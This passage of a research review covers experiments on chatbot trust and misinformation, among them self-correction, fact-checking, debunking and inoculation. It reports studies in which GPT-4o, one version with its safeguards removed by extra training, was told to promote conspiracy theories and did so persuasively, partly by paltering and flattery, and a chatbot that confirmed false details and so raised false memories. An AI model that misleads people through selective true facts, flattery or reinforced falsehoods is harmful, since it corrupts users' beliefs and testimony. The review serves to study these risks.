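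When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, the medical question seemed more uncertain, and that uncertainty was associated with lower trust in the doctor. According to Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, the effect on uncertainty was especially strong among people who think machines are more accurate and objective than humans, a belief called the positive machine heuristic. This is the best evidence here that prior beliefs about machines influence how people react to a conflict. But the effect appeared only among participants who found the doctor, Dr. Alex, relatively human-like. Dr. Alex and CareBot were also both chatbots, and the participants were not choosing a treatment for a serious illness. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years might think worse of CareBot instead.

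Researchers have compared chatbots with search engines more often, but they usually give each person only one of the two. In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) randomly assigned 95 Americans to use either a chatbot running GPT-3.5 or a replica of Google Search. One task was to check three statements from a news article, including the false claim that the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference ran from 7 to 15 December, when it ended on the 18th.

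When Xu and colleagues asked the chatbot whether a statement about a conference's dates was true, it confirmed the wrong dates, but it gave the right ones when asked when the conference was held. It also gave different answers to the same prompt about another statement. A participant who asked only once would not have noticed the inconsistency. About 71% of the chatbot group marked the false dates as true, and the group scored 5.83 out of 10 on the task, compared with 8.37 for the Google group.

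The chatbot and Google groups trusted their tools about equally, although the chatbot group rated the information it received as higher in quality (5.90 against 4.62). That higher rating had some basis, since everyone who used the chatbot correctly identified the first woman in space and her age, while some Google users picked the wrong name from a page that mentioned several. The chatbot group also finished all three tasks in about 11 minutes, compared with 19 for the Google group.

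Another experiment with GPT-3.5 did find greater trust in the chatbot. Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, asked people in India and Ireland to find out how many LGBTQIA+ politicians had held elected office in their countries. ChatGPT mislabelled some politicians as gay and invented others. Participants were still more likely to trust its information than Google's, according to University College Dublin, where the research took place. After interviewing participants, the researchers concluded that people may not check a wrong answer if it suits their views.

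Neither experiment shows which one people believe when a search result contradicts a chatbot, because participants did not have the two answers side by side. Xu and colleagues later ran a second experiment in which people could use both tools. These participants' results fell between those for each tool alone, and a strong belief in the accuracy of search results made the chatbot less effective. Yazan and colleagues also found that, when people could use the open web, those who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Trust therefore seems to affect whether people find a contradiction, but it remains unclear how much it affects which answer they choose once they have found one.

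### When a chatbot corrects its own mistake

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk. Drew then falsely claimed either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how strongly they believed this. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. They then rated their belief again and answered a questionnaire about Drew.

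All the ratings used seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

Drew's credibility was about 0.8 points higher when it corrected itself, a medium-sized difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Some participants took the correction as a sign that Drew was honest or learned from its mistakes. In the other groups, some people reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness. One said Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

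Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, but they did not measure trust before the error. The difference in trust might have arisen because outside corrections lowered it, because self-correction raised it, or for both reasons. Some people in the self-correction group also said they had not fully regained their trust.

The false belief weakened considerably in all three groups, but the experiment doesn't show that it disappeared. A fall of 2.8 points would take someone from 6 to 3.2, which is mild disbelief, and the paper reports the changes but not the final ratings. Every group received a correction, so we can't tell how much ratings would have fallen without one. Participants also didn't rate the claims before Drew made them. Many people already believe that spinach is full of iron, so some of the belief that the correction removed may not have come from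 Drew.

The three corrections may also have differed in effectiveness. The test statistics imply that the analysis covered only 102 people, 33 of them in the self-correction group. With groups this small, the results are compatible with self-correction reducing belief by about a point less than Dr. Kerry's correction, or by about two thirds of a point more.

Sen and Lee also found that people who had disclosed more about themselves to Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew delivered the correction (r = 0.38, against roughly zero in the other groups). They infer that a social bond makes a chatbot's corrections more effective. This finding is less certain than the credibility result. The correlation differed significantly from the one in Dr. Kerry's group, but comparing it with the one in the web-page group gives p ≈ 0.09. Participants described their relationship with Drew after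 the correction, so people whom Drew had persuaded may have remembered the conversation as more intimate.

The paper's claim that four measures of the relationship explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change is probably much too high. Its F statistic is consistent with a regression without a constant term, which measures variation from zero instead of from the group's average. By that method, predicting the average fall in belief for everyone would explain about 75% of the variation. The four measures would then account for roughly 30% of the differences between people, which is more consistent with a correlation of 0.38.

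Drew followed a script in which the second statement was always true, but real chatbots also change their answers for worse reasons. The chatbot that Xu and colleagues tested gave different answers to the same question without being given new information, and the warm models described earlier tended to agree with mistaken users. A person who takes every changed answer as a correction could give up a true belief for a false one.

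### Does a withdrawn claim keep its influence?

A person can accept that a claim was false and still reason as if it were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her new washing powder caused her rash, and later withdraws the claim. She may remember the withdrawal and still avoid the powder, because she has no other explanation for the rash. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes research suggesting that a correction should offer a coherent alternative explanation, such as an allergy to a new soap.

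*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* summarises a meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, in which corrections reduced the influence of misinformation but didn't fully erase it. How well they worked depended on their coherence, timing and repetition, the credibility of the source, and how well they fit the audience's worldview.

The effect very likely applies to false claims from chatbots, since a reader who loses an explanation needs another one, whatever the source of the first. The Drew experiment provides little evidence either way. Participants rated the claims immediately after the correction, while it was fresh in their minds, and did not have to use the information. A better test would be to ask participants a week later to plan meals for someone with an iron deficiency, and count how often they chose spinach. Even then, the spinach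 claim might be easier to correct than the one about washing powder, because the spinach claim doesn't explain an event.

Self-correction could help or hurt. Drew remained more credible, which should make its correction more persuasive, but a user who still trusts Drew may also give more weight to other things she remembers it saying. Corrections raise a further problem when the source meant to mislead.

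### How far doubt spreads after an error

Many people who discover that a chatbot has made something up go on trusting it as before. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that such experiences had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable, because someone who already expected a chatbot to make things up occasionally learns little from seeing it happen.

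Other people start to doubt all of a chatbot's answers after a single error. Some respondents did not know that chatbots invent facts until the survey showed them an example. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another trusted the chatbot completely if "it's ok to be wrong" and 70–80% when accuracy mattered.

People's reactions also depend on the kind of error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compared chatbot apologies, sorted people's reactions to three kinds of mistake. After a factual error, 9% expressed distrust and 12% said their trust would depend on how the AI performed in future. After a hallucination, the figures were 18% and 20%. Biased answers provoked less concern, and 40% of reactions to them described the error as minor.

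Some people in that study blamed a factual error on missing or outdated information. That explanation gives them a reason to doubt answers about recent events but not, for example, answers about human anatomy. If they decide instead that the chatbot is dishonest, they have reason to doubt all its answers, as the participant who accused Drew of lying seems to have done. That may be why admitting an error helps, although trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after repeated failures, while showing that the system had improved raised trust above its original level.

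General doubt can lead to worse decisions when the chatbot is usually right. The user in the earlier example accepted 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. If an error raises her acceptance threshold by 0.5 without changing her discernment, she accepts about 63% of true answers and 23% of false ones. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, her share of correct decisions falls from 78% to about 65%. She would do better to become warier only of the kind of question the chatbot got wrong, but she can rarely tell from one error what kind that is.

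Few experiments directly measure how often people who have learned to doubt a chatbot also reject its true answers. Jones and colleagues could not measure this among the students in their experiment because the AI's final answer was always false.

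## Can a chatbot persuade people of a falsehood, and do they pass it on?

A chatbot can talk undecided people into a falsehood about as well as it can talk them out of one. In four experiments published in 2026, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that researchers had told to argue for or against it. People who heard the case for the theory believed it more afterwards, and their trust in AI rose more than that of people who heard the case against it. But they became hardly more willing to post in support of the theory, while people who heard the case against it became much less willing.

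### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

Earlier experiments had shown that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which raised the worry that they could strengthen it just as well. To test this, the researchers asked participants to describe a theory they were unsure about. Common choices included the Kennedy assassination, the 9/11 attacks and election fraud. Participants rated their confidence that the theory was true from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued.

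Each participant exchanged up to ten messages with the model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and then rated the theory again. Study 1, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had largely removed through extra training. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 when it argued against it. Study 2, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o. Despite its safeguards, it promoted the theories when told to and was again about equally persuasive in both directions.

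No group went without a conversation, so the 25.7-point gap between the two groups in Study 1 is firmer evidence than the change within either group alone. The model persuaded participants even though they knew they were talking to an AI and the consent form had warned them that the information might be inaccurate. However, they gave their second rating immediately after hearing one side of the argument, when its influence was probably strongest.

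The results might have been different with people who had already made up their minds. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students discussed difficult reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, and learned the right answer after each conversation. The last question was one the student had been unsure about, and the model persuaded 82% of students when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the four experiments, the model was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer only if students had been very confident in their first answer.

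This may be because students who are confidently right can often explain why, while those who are confidently wrong may be unable to defend their reasons when someone questions them. Undecided students have few reasons either way, so they have little to test the model's argument against.

### Misleading people with true statements

In Study 3, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories were about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.8 points, about two thirds less than in Study 1.

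Part of the reduction came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to promote a theory, the model did not really do so. Often it began by advocating the theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Removing them from the average gives a rough figure for the conversations in which the model did as instructed:

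(4.8 + 0.15 × 14.4) / 0.85 ≈ 8 points

Even when instructed to be truthful, a model that did argue for a conspiracy theory was still fairly persuasive. The researchers had a second AI system, connected to a search engine, score each factual claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). In Study 1, claims averaged 70 when the model promoted a theory and 79 when it argued against one. In Study 3, which used the truthfulness instruction, the averages were 90 and 91, so the claims promoting conspiracy theories were about as accurate as those refuting them.

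Paltering means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot could tell a user that Jack Ruby shot Lee Harvey Oswald two days after President Kennedy's death, before Oswald could stand trial, and that the US government kept some records of the assassination secret for decades. Both statements are true, but together, without further context, they suggest that someone silenced Oswald and that the government covered it up. The user could look up each statement and find nothing wrong, because the chatbot misleads her through its choice of facts.

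Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, may also explain much of the persuasion in the earlier experiments. In the quarter of conversations where the chatbot's claims were most accurate, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, and some theories have more suggestive facts supporting them than others, so these figures do not isolate the effect of accuracy. But they suggest that a chatbot can mislead people without telling many outright lies.

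This limits what fact-checking can achieve, because a tool that verifies a chatbot's statements one by one would pass most of a well-made paltering argument. The user would need to ask what the chatbot had left out, which is hard to do on an unfamiliar subject. Instructing a chatbot to be truthful is easy and evidently useful, but an operator who wants it to mislead people would leave that instruction out.

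### Refusals and corrections

The developer's safeguards matter more in that case, because an operator cannot remove them by changing the instructions. Study 4 compared four models newer than GPT-4o: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,272 participants to one of the models and to an argument for or against the participant's theory. The instructions allowed the models to lie.

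GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, whereas GPT-4o, from the same company, had complied in Study 2. Across the experiments, the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth among models with standard safeguards. Whether a chatbot will promote a falsehood therefore depends on choices its developer made, which users usually cannot see. Someone using a shop's or a clinic's chatbot may not know which model it runs on.

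Participants who had heard the case for a theory also received a correction. They first read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked with GPT-4o, which explained what was wrong with each false claim. It had the transcript of the earlier conversation and the instructions given to the AI for that conversation. Afterwards, participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

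This is encouraging, but the correcting model had advantages that a doctor or a journalist would lack. It had exact information about what the participant had heard and about the first model's instructions to persuade. Participants had also just learned that they had probably been misled, which gave them a good reason to doubt the theory before hearing any counter-evidence. Outside the laboratory, people aren't told when a chatbot has misled them. As in the experiment with the chatbot Drew, participants also gave their final ratings while the correction was fresh.

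Without a correction, arguing for a conspiracy theory and arguing against one changed beliefs by similar amounts on average, but arguing against one produced more very large changes. The researchers suggest that the truth may have an advantage in lasting or consequential changes of mind, but say that this needs more research. Chatbots can also counter emerging conspiracy theories, including some that followed assassinations, as Uko reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (2026).

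### Trust before and after persuasion

Unlike the study by Yazan and colleagues, the conspiracy experiments measured trust beforehand. Participants rated the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" before and after the conversation. For each additional standard deviation of initial trust, belief moved 5.4 points further in the direction the model was arguing. Since the average change was 13 points, this would mean a change of roughly 18 points for a person whose trust was one standard deviation above average and 8 points for a person one standard deviation below.

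People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, both when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and when it argued against one. As in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, trust seems mainly to have lowered people's threshold for accepting claims. The finding is not entirely secure, because an earlier analysis of the first three experiments found no consistent role for trust. The researchers also measured people's initial trust but did not manipulate it, so the effect may reflect other differences, such as high-trust people being more open to persuasion by anyone.

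When conversations only argued against conspiracy theories, they also tended to reduce belief more among people who trusted AI more, but the size of this effect varied. In one experiment, *Just the Facts* (2026) estimated that the conversation reduced belief by 8.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average and by 11.9 points among those one standard deviation above. That difference, about 1.6 points per standard deviation, could be due to chance. In other samples, the estimated difference was about 2.9 to 4.7 points per standard deviation and was much less likely to be due to chance.

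Frequent AI users moved about 4.2 points less than others in the conspiracy experiments. They may have learned from experience how fluently a chatbot can defend a weak position, or people who find its arguments new may be more impressed by them. But frequent users in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues also tended to trust chatbots more. For someone who uses AI often and trusts it more than average, the effects of use and trust would largely cancel out. To identify the most persuadable group, researchers would therefore need to ask people how often they use chatbots as well as how much they trust them.

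Jones and colleagues analyzed the conversations and found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Students with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard, resisted best. These are correlations, and it may simply have been easier for a model to flatter students who were already being persuaded. They do fit the earlier findings on warm chatbots.

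Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more among people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory. They also rated the model's arguments as stronger, said it told them more that was new to them, and found it more collaborative. A chatbot that promotes a theory can build on what participants already find plausible, whereas one that refutes it has to contradict them. People in the political experiment described earlier likewise trusted chatbots less when the answers challenged their views. Conspiracy theories also tend to include obscure details, which are more likely to be new to participants than the official account.

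If trust makes people easier to persuade and being misled increases their trust, one successful deception could make the next one easier. The conspiracy experiments did not test this, because the participants' next conversation was a correction. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who had been misled did not become warier unless they received feedback.

Even students who received feedback had trouble telling why their chatbot was wrong. Those whose chatbot had argued for four wrong answers in a row could tell that it was often incorrect, but when asked why, they gave nearly the same rating to honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to deliberate instructions to mislead (5.9). The difference matters because an adviser that makes mistakes may still be worth consulting on other subjects, while there is little reason to consult one that has been instructed to deceive.

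### Do people share what the chatbot told them?

In Study 4, the researchers had participants write mock social media posts about their conspiracy theory. Arguments for and against the theory had changed private belief by similar amounts, but they had very different effects on sharing. Sharing of posts that supported the theory fell by 23.9 points among people who had heard the case against it, and rose only a little among those who had heard the case for it.

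Concern for reputation could explain this. Research on fake news has found that people who share it lose standing with others, so someone whose confidence in a theory has risen from 50% to 64% may still think it too risky to endorse in public. Someone whose confidence has fallen to 38% has no reason to take the risk. The large changes in belief may also have contributed. A person who half believed a theory and is then convinced that it is false has no reason to post in its favour, but a person whose belief has risen only modestly is still unsure and may prefer to say nothing.

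However, the posts were not published, so they could not bring participants embarrassment or approval from friends or strangers. On a real platform, a conspiracy theory might earn its author a good deal of attention. Only the researchers were certain to read the posts, and participants may have guessed that academics disapprove of conspiracy theories and written accordingly, which would reduce the number of supportive posts in both groups. Other studies have found that people's stated willingness to share political news correlates with what they share on Twitter, but those studies looked at existing articles, not posts people write themselves.

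People can also pass a claim on privately. A woman who would never endorse a theory publicly might mention it to her sister or forward a screenshot of the chatbot's answer to a family group. Private sharing carries less risk to her reputation, so the asymmetry in the mock posts may not apply to it. A small average increase in sharing could also matter if one of the few people who post has a large following.

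An older experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political news headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact check by ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to reveal that fact check, and some saw a fact check written by people.

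ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. It did much worse with the 20 true headlines, labelling three as true and four as false, and giving uncertain verdicts on 13. The table compares people who always saw its verdicts with people who saw no fact checks.

| Headlines | Change in belief (percentage points) | Change in willingness to share (percentage points) |
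|---|---|---|
| True, and ChatGPT confirmed them (3) | No detectable change | +11.1 |
| True, but ChatGPT called them false (4) | −12.8 | No detectable change |
| False, and ChatGPT was unsure (2) | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False, and ChatGPT called them false (18) | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones or favor true ones when sharing. Fact checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18.1 points and the gap in sharing by 9.0. Most of the gain came from greater acceptance of true headlines. ChatGPT rarely confirmed true headlines, which helps to explain why its fact checks did so poorly.

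The rise in sharing of false headlines is the most worrying result, but it comes from only two headlines and barely reached statistical significance. Readers may have taken a reply such as "It is possible that..." as mild support. Newer chatbots that can search the web should be able to confirm far more true stories. It is less clear that people would respond better when these chatbots still give uncertain answers. Because ChatGPT never called a false headline true, the experiment does not show how much more people would share a false headline if it did.

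Participants who could choose whether to see a fact check split into two groups, as the checkers did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. About half opened most of the fact checks, and the rest opened few. People were 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines they had checked, whatever the verdict, especially if they had a positive attitude to AI. They were also 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false.

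People who saw the same verdicts without having a choice did not become more likely to believe those headlines, so the result does not show that the fact checks backfired. The people who chose to look probably differed from the rest at the start, as with the optional button in the ginger experiment. The result for attitudes to AI has the same problem, so it does not show that trust in ChatGPT makes people share more.

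### False memories

People can also pass on a chatbot's falsehood as something they saw themselves. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

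One group answered the questions in an online survey. Another answered them for a scripted "AI police chatbot", which moved on to the next question without commenting. For a third group, a chatbot running GPT-4 commented on each answer. If a participant accepted the false detail about the car, the chatbot said this was correct and added that the camera had probably captured footage of the vehicle. A control group answered no questions at this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that people reported as true.

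| Questioned by | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The chatbot that commented on answers produced more than three times as many false memories as no questioning, and significantly more than either the survey or the scripted chatbot. The scripted chatbot did not differ detectably from the survey. The chat format therefore seems to matter less than a chatbot confirming and elaborating on a false detail. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that the participant's answer did not match the records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

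False memories in the chatbot group were as common after a week as on the first day, but the control group's errors had nearly doubled, so the gap narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16. Chan and colleagues also report that the chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories. Any false memory scored at least 1 out of 3 on their confidence scale, yet the control group averaged 0.48, so they must have counted people without false memories as zeros. Part of the doubling therefore reflects how many false memories people had rather than how sure they were of each one.

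It is also hard to say how many of these were memories in the strict sense, because the test counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale. A participant who could not recall a car might have answered "yes" only because she believed a police chatbot that had just told her there was one and seemed to have access to the records. This may be just as bad for a police investigation, since she would still give the false detail in her statement and might not say where it came from.

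Trust did not clearly predict who would be misled. People who rated the AI as more trustworthy formed slightly more false memories, but this could easily be due to chance (coefficient 0.15, standard error 0.18). A small relationship is still possible, and participants gave their ratings only after the questioning. People less familiar with chatbots were more susceptible, which fits the smaller shifts in belief among frequent AI users. However, people more familiar with AI in general were also more susceptible.

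The police chatbot had unusual authority and was instructed to reinforce the false details. An ordinary assistant might introduce such details less conspicuously. Sen and Lee cite another experiment, *Slip through the chat*, in which subtly inserting false information into chatbot conversations also increased false memories.

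## Can a chatbot help people resist misinformation?

Chatbots can weaken people's existing false beliefs, sometimes for months, but there is little evidence that they make people better at judging new claims on their own. In the best-known study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Among those who discussed the theory with a chatbot, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

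### Answering each believer's own evidence

Debunking, or arguing against a false claim that a person believes or is unsure of, has a poor record with conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues suspected that this was partly because believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. Believers may also accept the same theory for different reasons, so a standard leaflet about the Kennedy assassination will not address everyone's reasons. A language model can respond to whatever evidence a person brings up.

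Participants described a theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation, lasting about eight minutes, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model received their evidence and was instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The control group talked with the model about an unrelated subject.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. But only 27% of those who heard the counterarguments in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing. The effect was smaller, about six points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview.

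This chatbot seems to have persuaded people with facts. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that 99% of the chatbot's arguments in a fact-checked sample were true. This matters because chatbots can argue for conspiracy theories about as effectively as against them.

Later experiments found similar effects with other models and other beliefs. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, was published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The study involved 1,224 people who believed such theories. Some discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some chatted with the model about working from home, and some only read a notice calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief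 by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the notice.

Participants in such experiments may guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. But the notice made the researchers' view clear and had little effect, so the arguments must have caused most of the conversation's effect. Among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, the conversation also improved that view by about seven points on a 100-point scale.

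It is less clear how long this lasted. In the debunking group, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was 70.3 about a month later. Some of the drop at one month would probably have happened without the conversation, because people chosen for their high ratings tend to give lower ones the next time, and belief in the control group had also drifted down. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained.

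### Does debunking require trust in the AI?

Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. But the conversation still lowered belief among people with minimal trust, typically by about 10 points, compared with an average of roughly 14 across the two experiments. Trust therefore seems helpful but not necessary for debunking. To test this more directly, researchers have changed who people think they are talking to.

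In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a human-like style. After the conversations, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference to these reductions.

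This suggests that people were responding to the arguments more than to their source. *Just the Facts*, which tested eight versions of the debunking conversation, suggests the same. The effect persisted in most of them, but according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, it disappeared when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

The label experiment has some weaknesses. Only 45% of the people in the "expert" group clearly described a human in their later comments, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the results. Boissin and colleagues also report that the data favoured a statistical model without the label and style over one that included them by about 518,000 to one. But the larger model had six extra terms for the ways label and style might matter, so the evidence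 against each is only about nine to one if it is spread evenly among them.

An equal effect also does not show that trust is irrelevant. If participants trusted an AI and an unnamed expert equally, the two labels would work equally well even if trust mattered a great deal. Boissin similarly says in Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the source may still matter in other settings.

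The AI label did matter in a more recent experiment. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Those who debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with what they knew was an AI lowered their belief by 7.9 points relative to a control group. Those who thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lowered theirs by 13.8 points. Participants rated the AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide, although the researchers had expected the AI label to work better because a machine might seem more neutral and less judgemental.

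The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of those given the human label, who doubted that their partner was human. The AI group was not deceived about its partner. If the excluded people had not changed their minds, the average fall for everyone given the human label would be about 8.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the AI label (both before subtracting the control group's small change). If they had changed as much as the AI group, the fall would be about 11 points. The human label probably had some advantage, but "nearly twice as effective" is the result for people who believed their partner was human.

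Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, and that opinions of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Another possibility is that Boissin's "expert" label drew attention to competence, while a student or trainee social worker might seem to have no stake in the argument.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, manipulated trust more directly. They had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. In the stronger version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

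Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after people talked with the chatbot. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, about 72% as much. People who had read that warning wrote more and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring the chatbot. The same warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Suspicion about the chatbot's motives on the topic being discussed may therefore make it less persuasive than general distrust of AI does.

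### Winning trust by giving both sides

A debunking chatbot can only help people willing to talk to it, and convinced conspiracy believers might avoid one designed to contradict them. One proposed solution is a balanced news chatbot, which offers articles from opposing sides and lets the user choose. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested one called Infobot in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*. It displayed eight headlines about climate change, four from a mainstream perspective and four from an "alternative" one, and summarised the articles people picked. Users had to read at least four.

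People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than people with weak ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In the first study, with 177 people, their average trust ratings were 5.48 and 4.39 out of 7, respectively. The second study, which selected people for their views on climate change conspiracies, found nearly the same gap (5.54 against 4.54), though with only 58 people.

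Infobot may have won that trust by including views that these users feel the mainstream media suppress. But they may not have engaged much with mainstream views. In the first study, both groups chose a similar mix of articles, but people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time on three of the four mainstream ones. They spent an average of 13 seconds on one of these articles, compared with 30 seconds for the other group. They also read one alternative article more quickly, so some of the difference may be due to reading habits. The conspiracy believers also tended to be younger than the other group.

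Dubey and colleagues see such chatbots as a promising way to reduce polarisation, but they did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. The design could also do harm by creating false balance, a familiar problem in news coverage of climate change. Two of the four alternative articles alleged a secret plot and the other two opposed climate "alarmism". Showing as many of these as mainstream articles could suggest to an undecided reader that the evidence is evenly divided, and a reader who trusts the chatbot's selection may be especially likely to be misled. A debunking chatbot also engages with the believer's evidence, but it explains why that evidence is wrong.

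### When people trust the fact-checker but don't follow it

A chatbot could instead gain trust by crediting its answers to an institution that people already trust. Lim (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, tested this in Singapore, where trust in the government is high. The 527 participants saw screenshots of a WhatsApp chatbot that labelled 16 headlines true or false, and half of the labels were deliberately wrong. The screenshots credited the labels to a government website, a leading newspaper, an AI system or nobody.

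| Fact-checker named | Stated trust (1 to 7) | Labels followed |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 5.45 | 58% |
| Newspaper | 5.01 | 61% |
| AI system | 4.51 | 68% |
| None | not applicable | 61% |

People followed the tool's labels least when the government endorsed it, even though they said they trusted the government most. Individuals who reported high trust in the government also tended to follow the tool less when the government endorsed it, and they judged the headlines less accurately. Half of the labels were wrong, so ignoring them cannot by itself explain the lower accuracy.

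Lim suggests that people may trust the government to supply information but not to judge claims about itself. Many of the headlines were about government policy, including a false one about a plan to increase the population to ten million. An AI system may have seemed more impartial, in line with the positive machine heuristic. The participants in the COVID-19 experiment took the opposite view of AI. Timing may explain the difference, because Lim chose the headlines in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when fewer people had seen a chatbot make things up.

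Because participants followed the AI more than the other fact-checkers, its labels helped them most when the labels were right and misled them most when the labels were wrong. Across all the fact-checkers, participants judged 71% of headlines correctly when the label was right, but only 47% when it was wrong. The experiment can't show whether such a chatbot would help overall, because it had no comparison group that saw headlines without labels.

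### Preparing people before they meet a falsehood

These chatbots all address claims people have already encountered. Inoculation tries to prepare people beforehand by exposing them to weakened misinformation and having them practise refuting it, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system. Szabó, Yang and colleagues built a chatbot called Forty to lead this practice (*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, 2026). It presents a misconception, such as one about binge drinking, and guides the user towards an argument against it.

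The researchers recruited 65 people and analysed the results of 61. Each person completed four lessons, on binge drinking, dental hygiene, protecting nature, and exercise and mental health. They prepared for one lesson by talking to Forty, for another by reading an essay supporting the truth, and for a third by writing their own refutations. They did not prepare for the remaining one. In every lesson, they then read a persuasive but false essay. They used a 15-point scale to rate how certain they were of a true statement at the start, after preparing and after reading the false essay.

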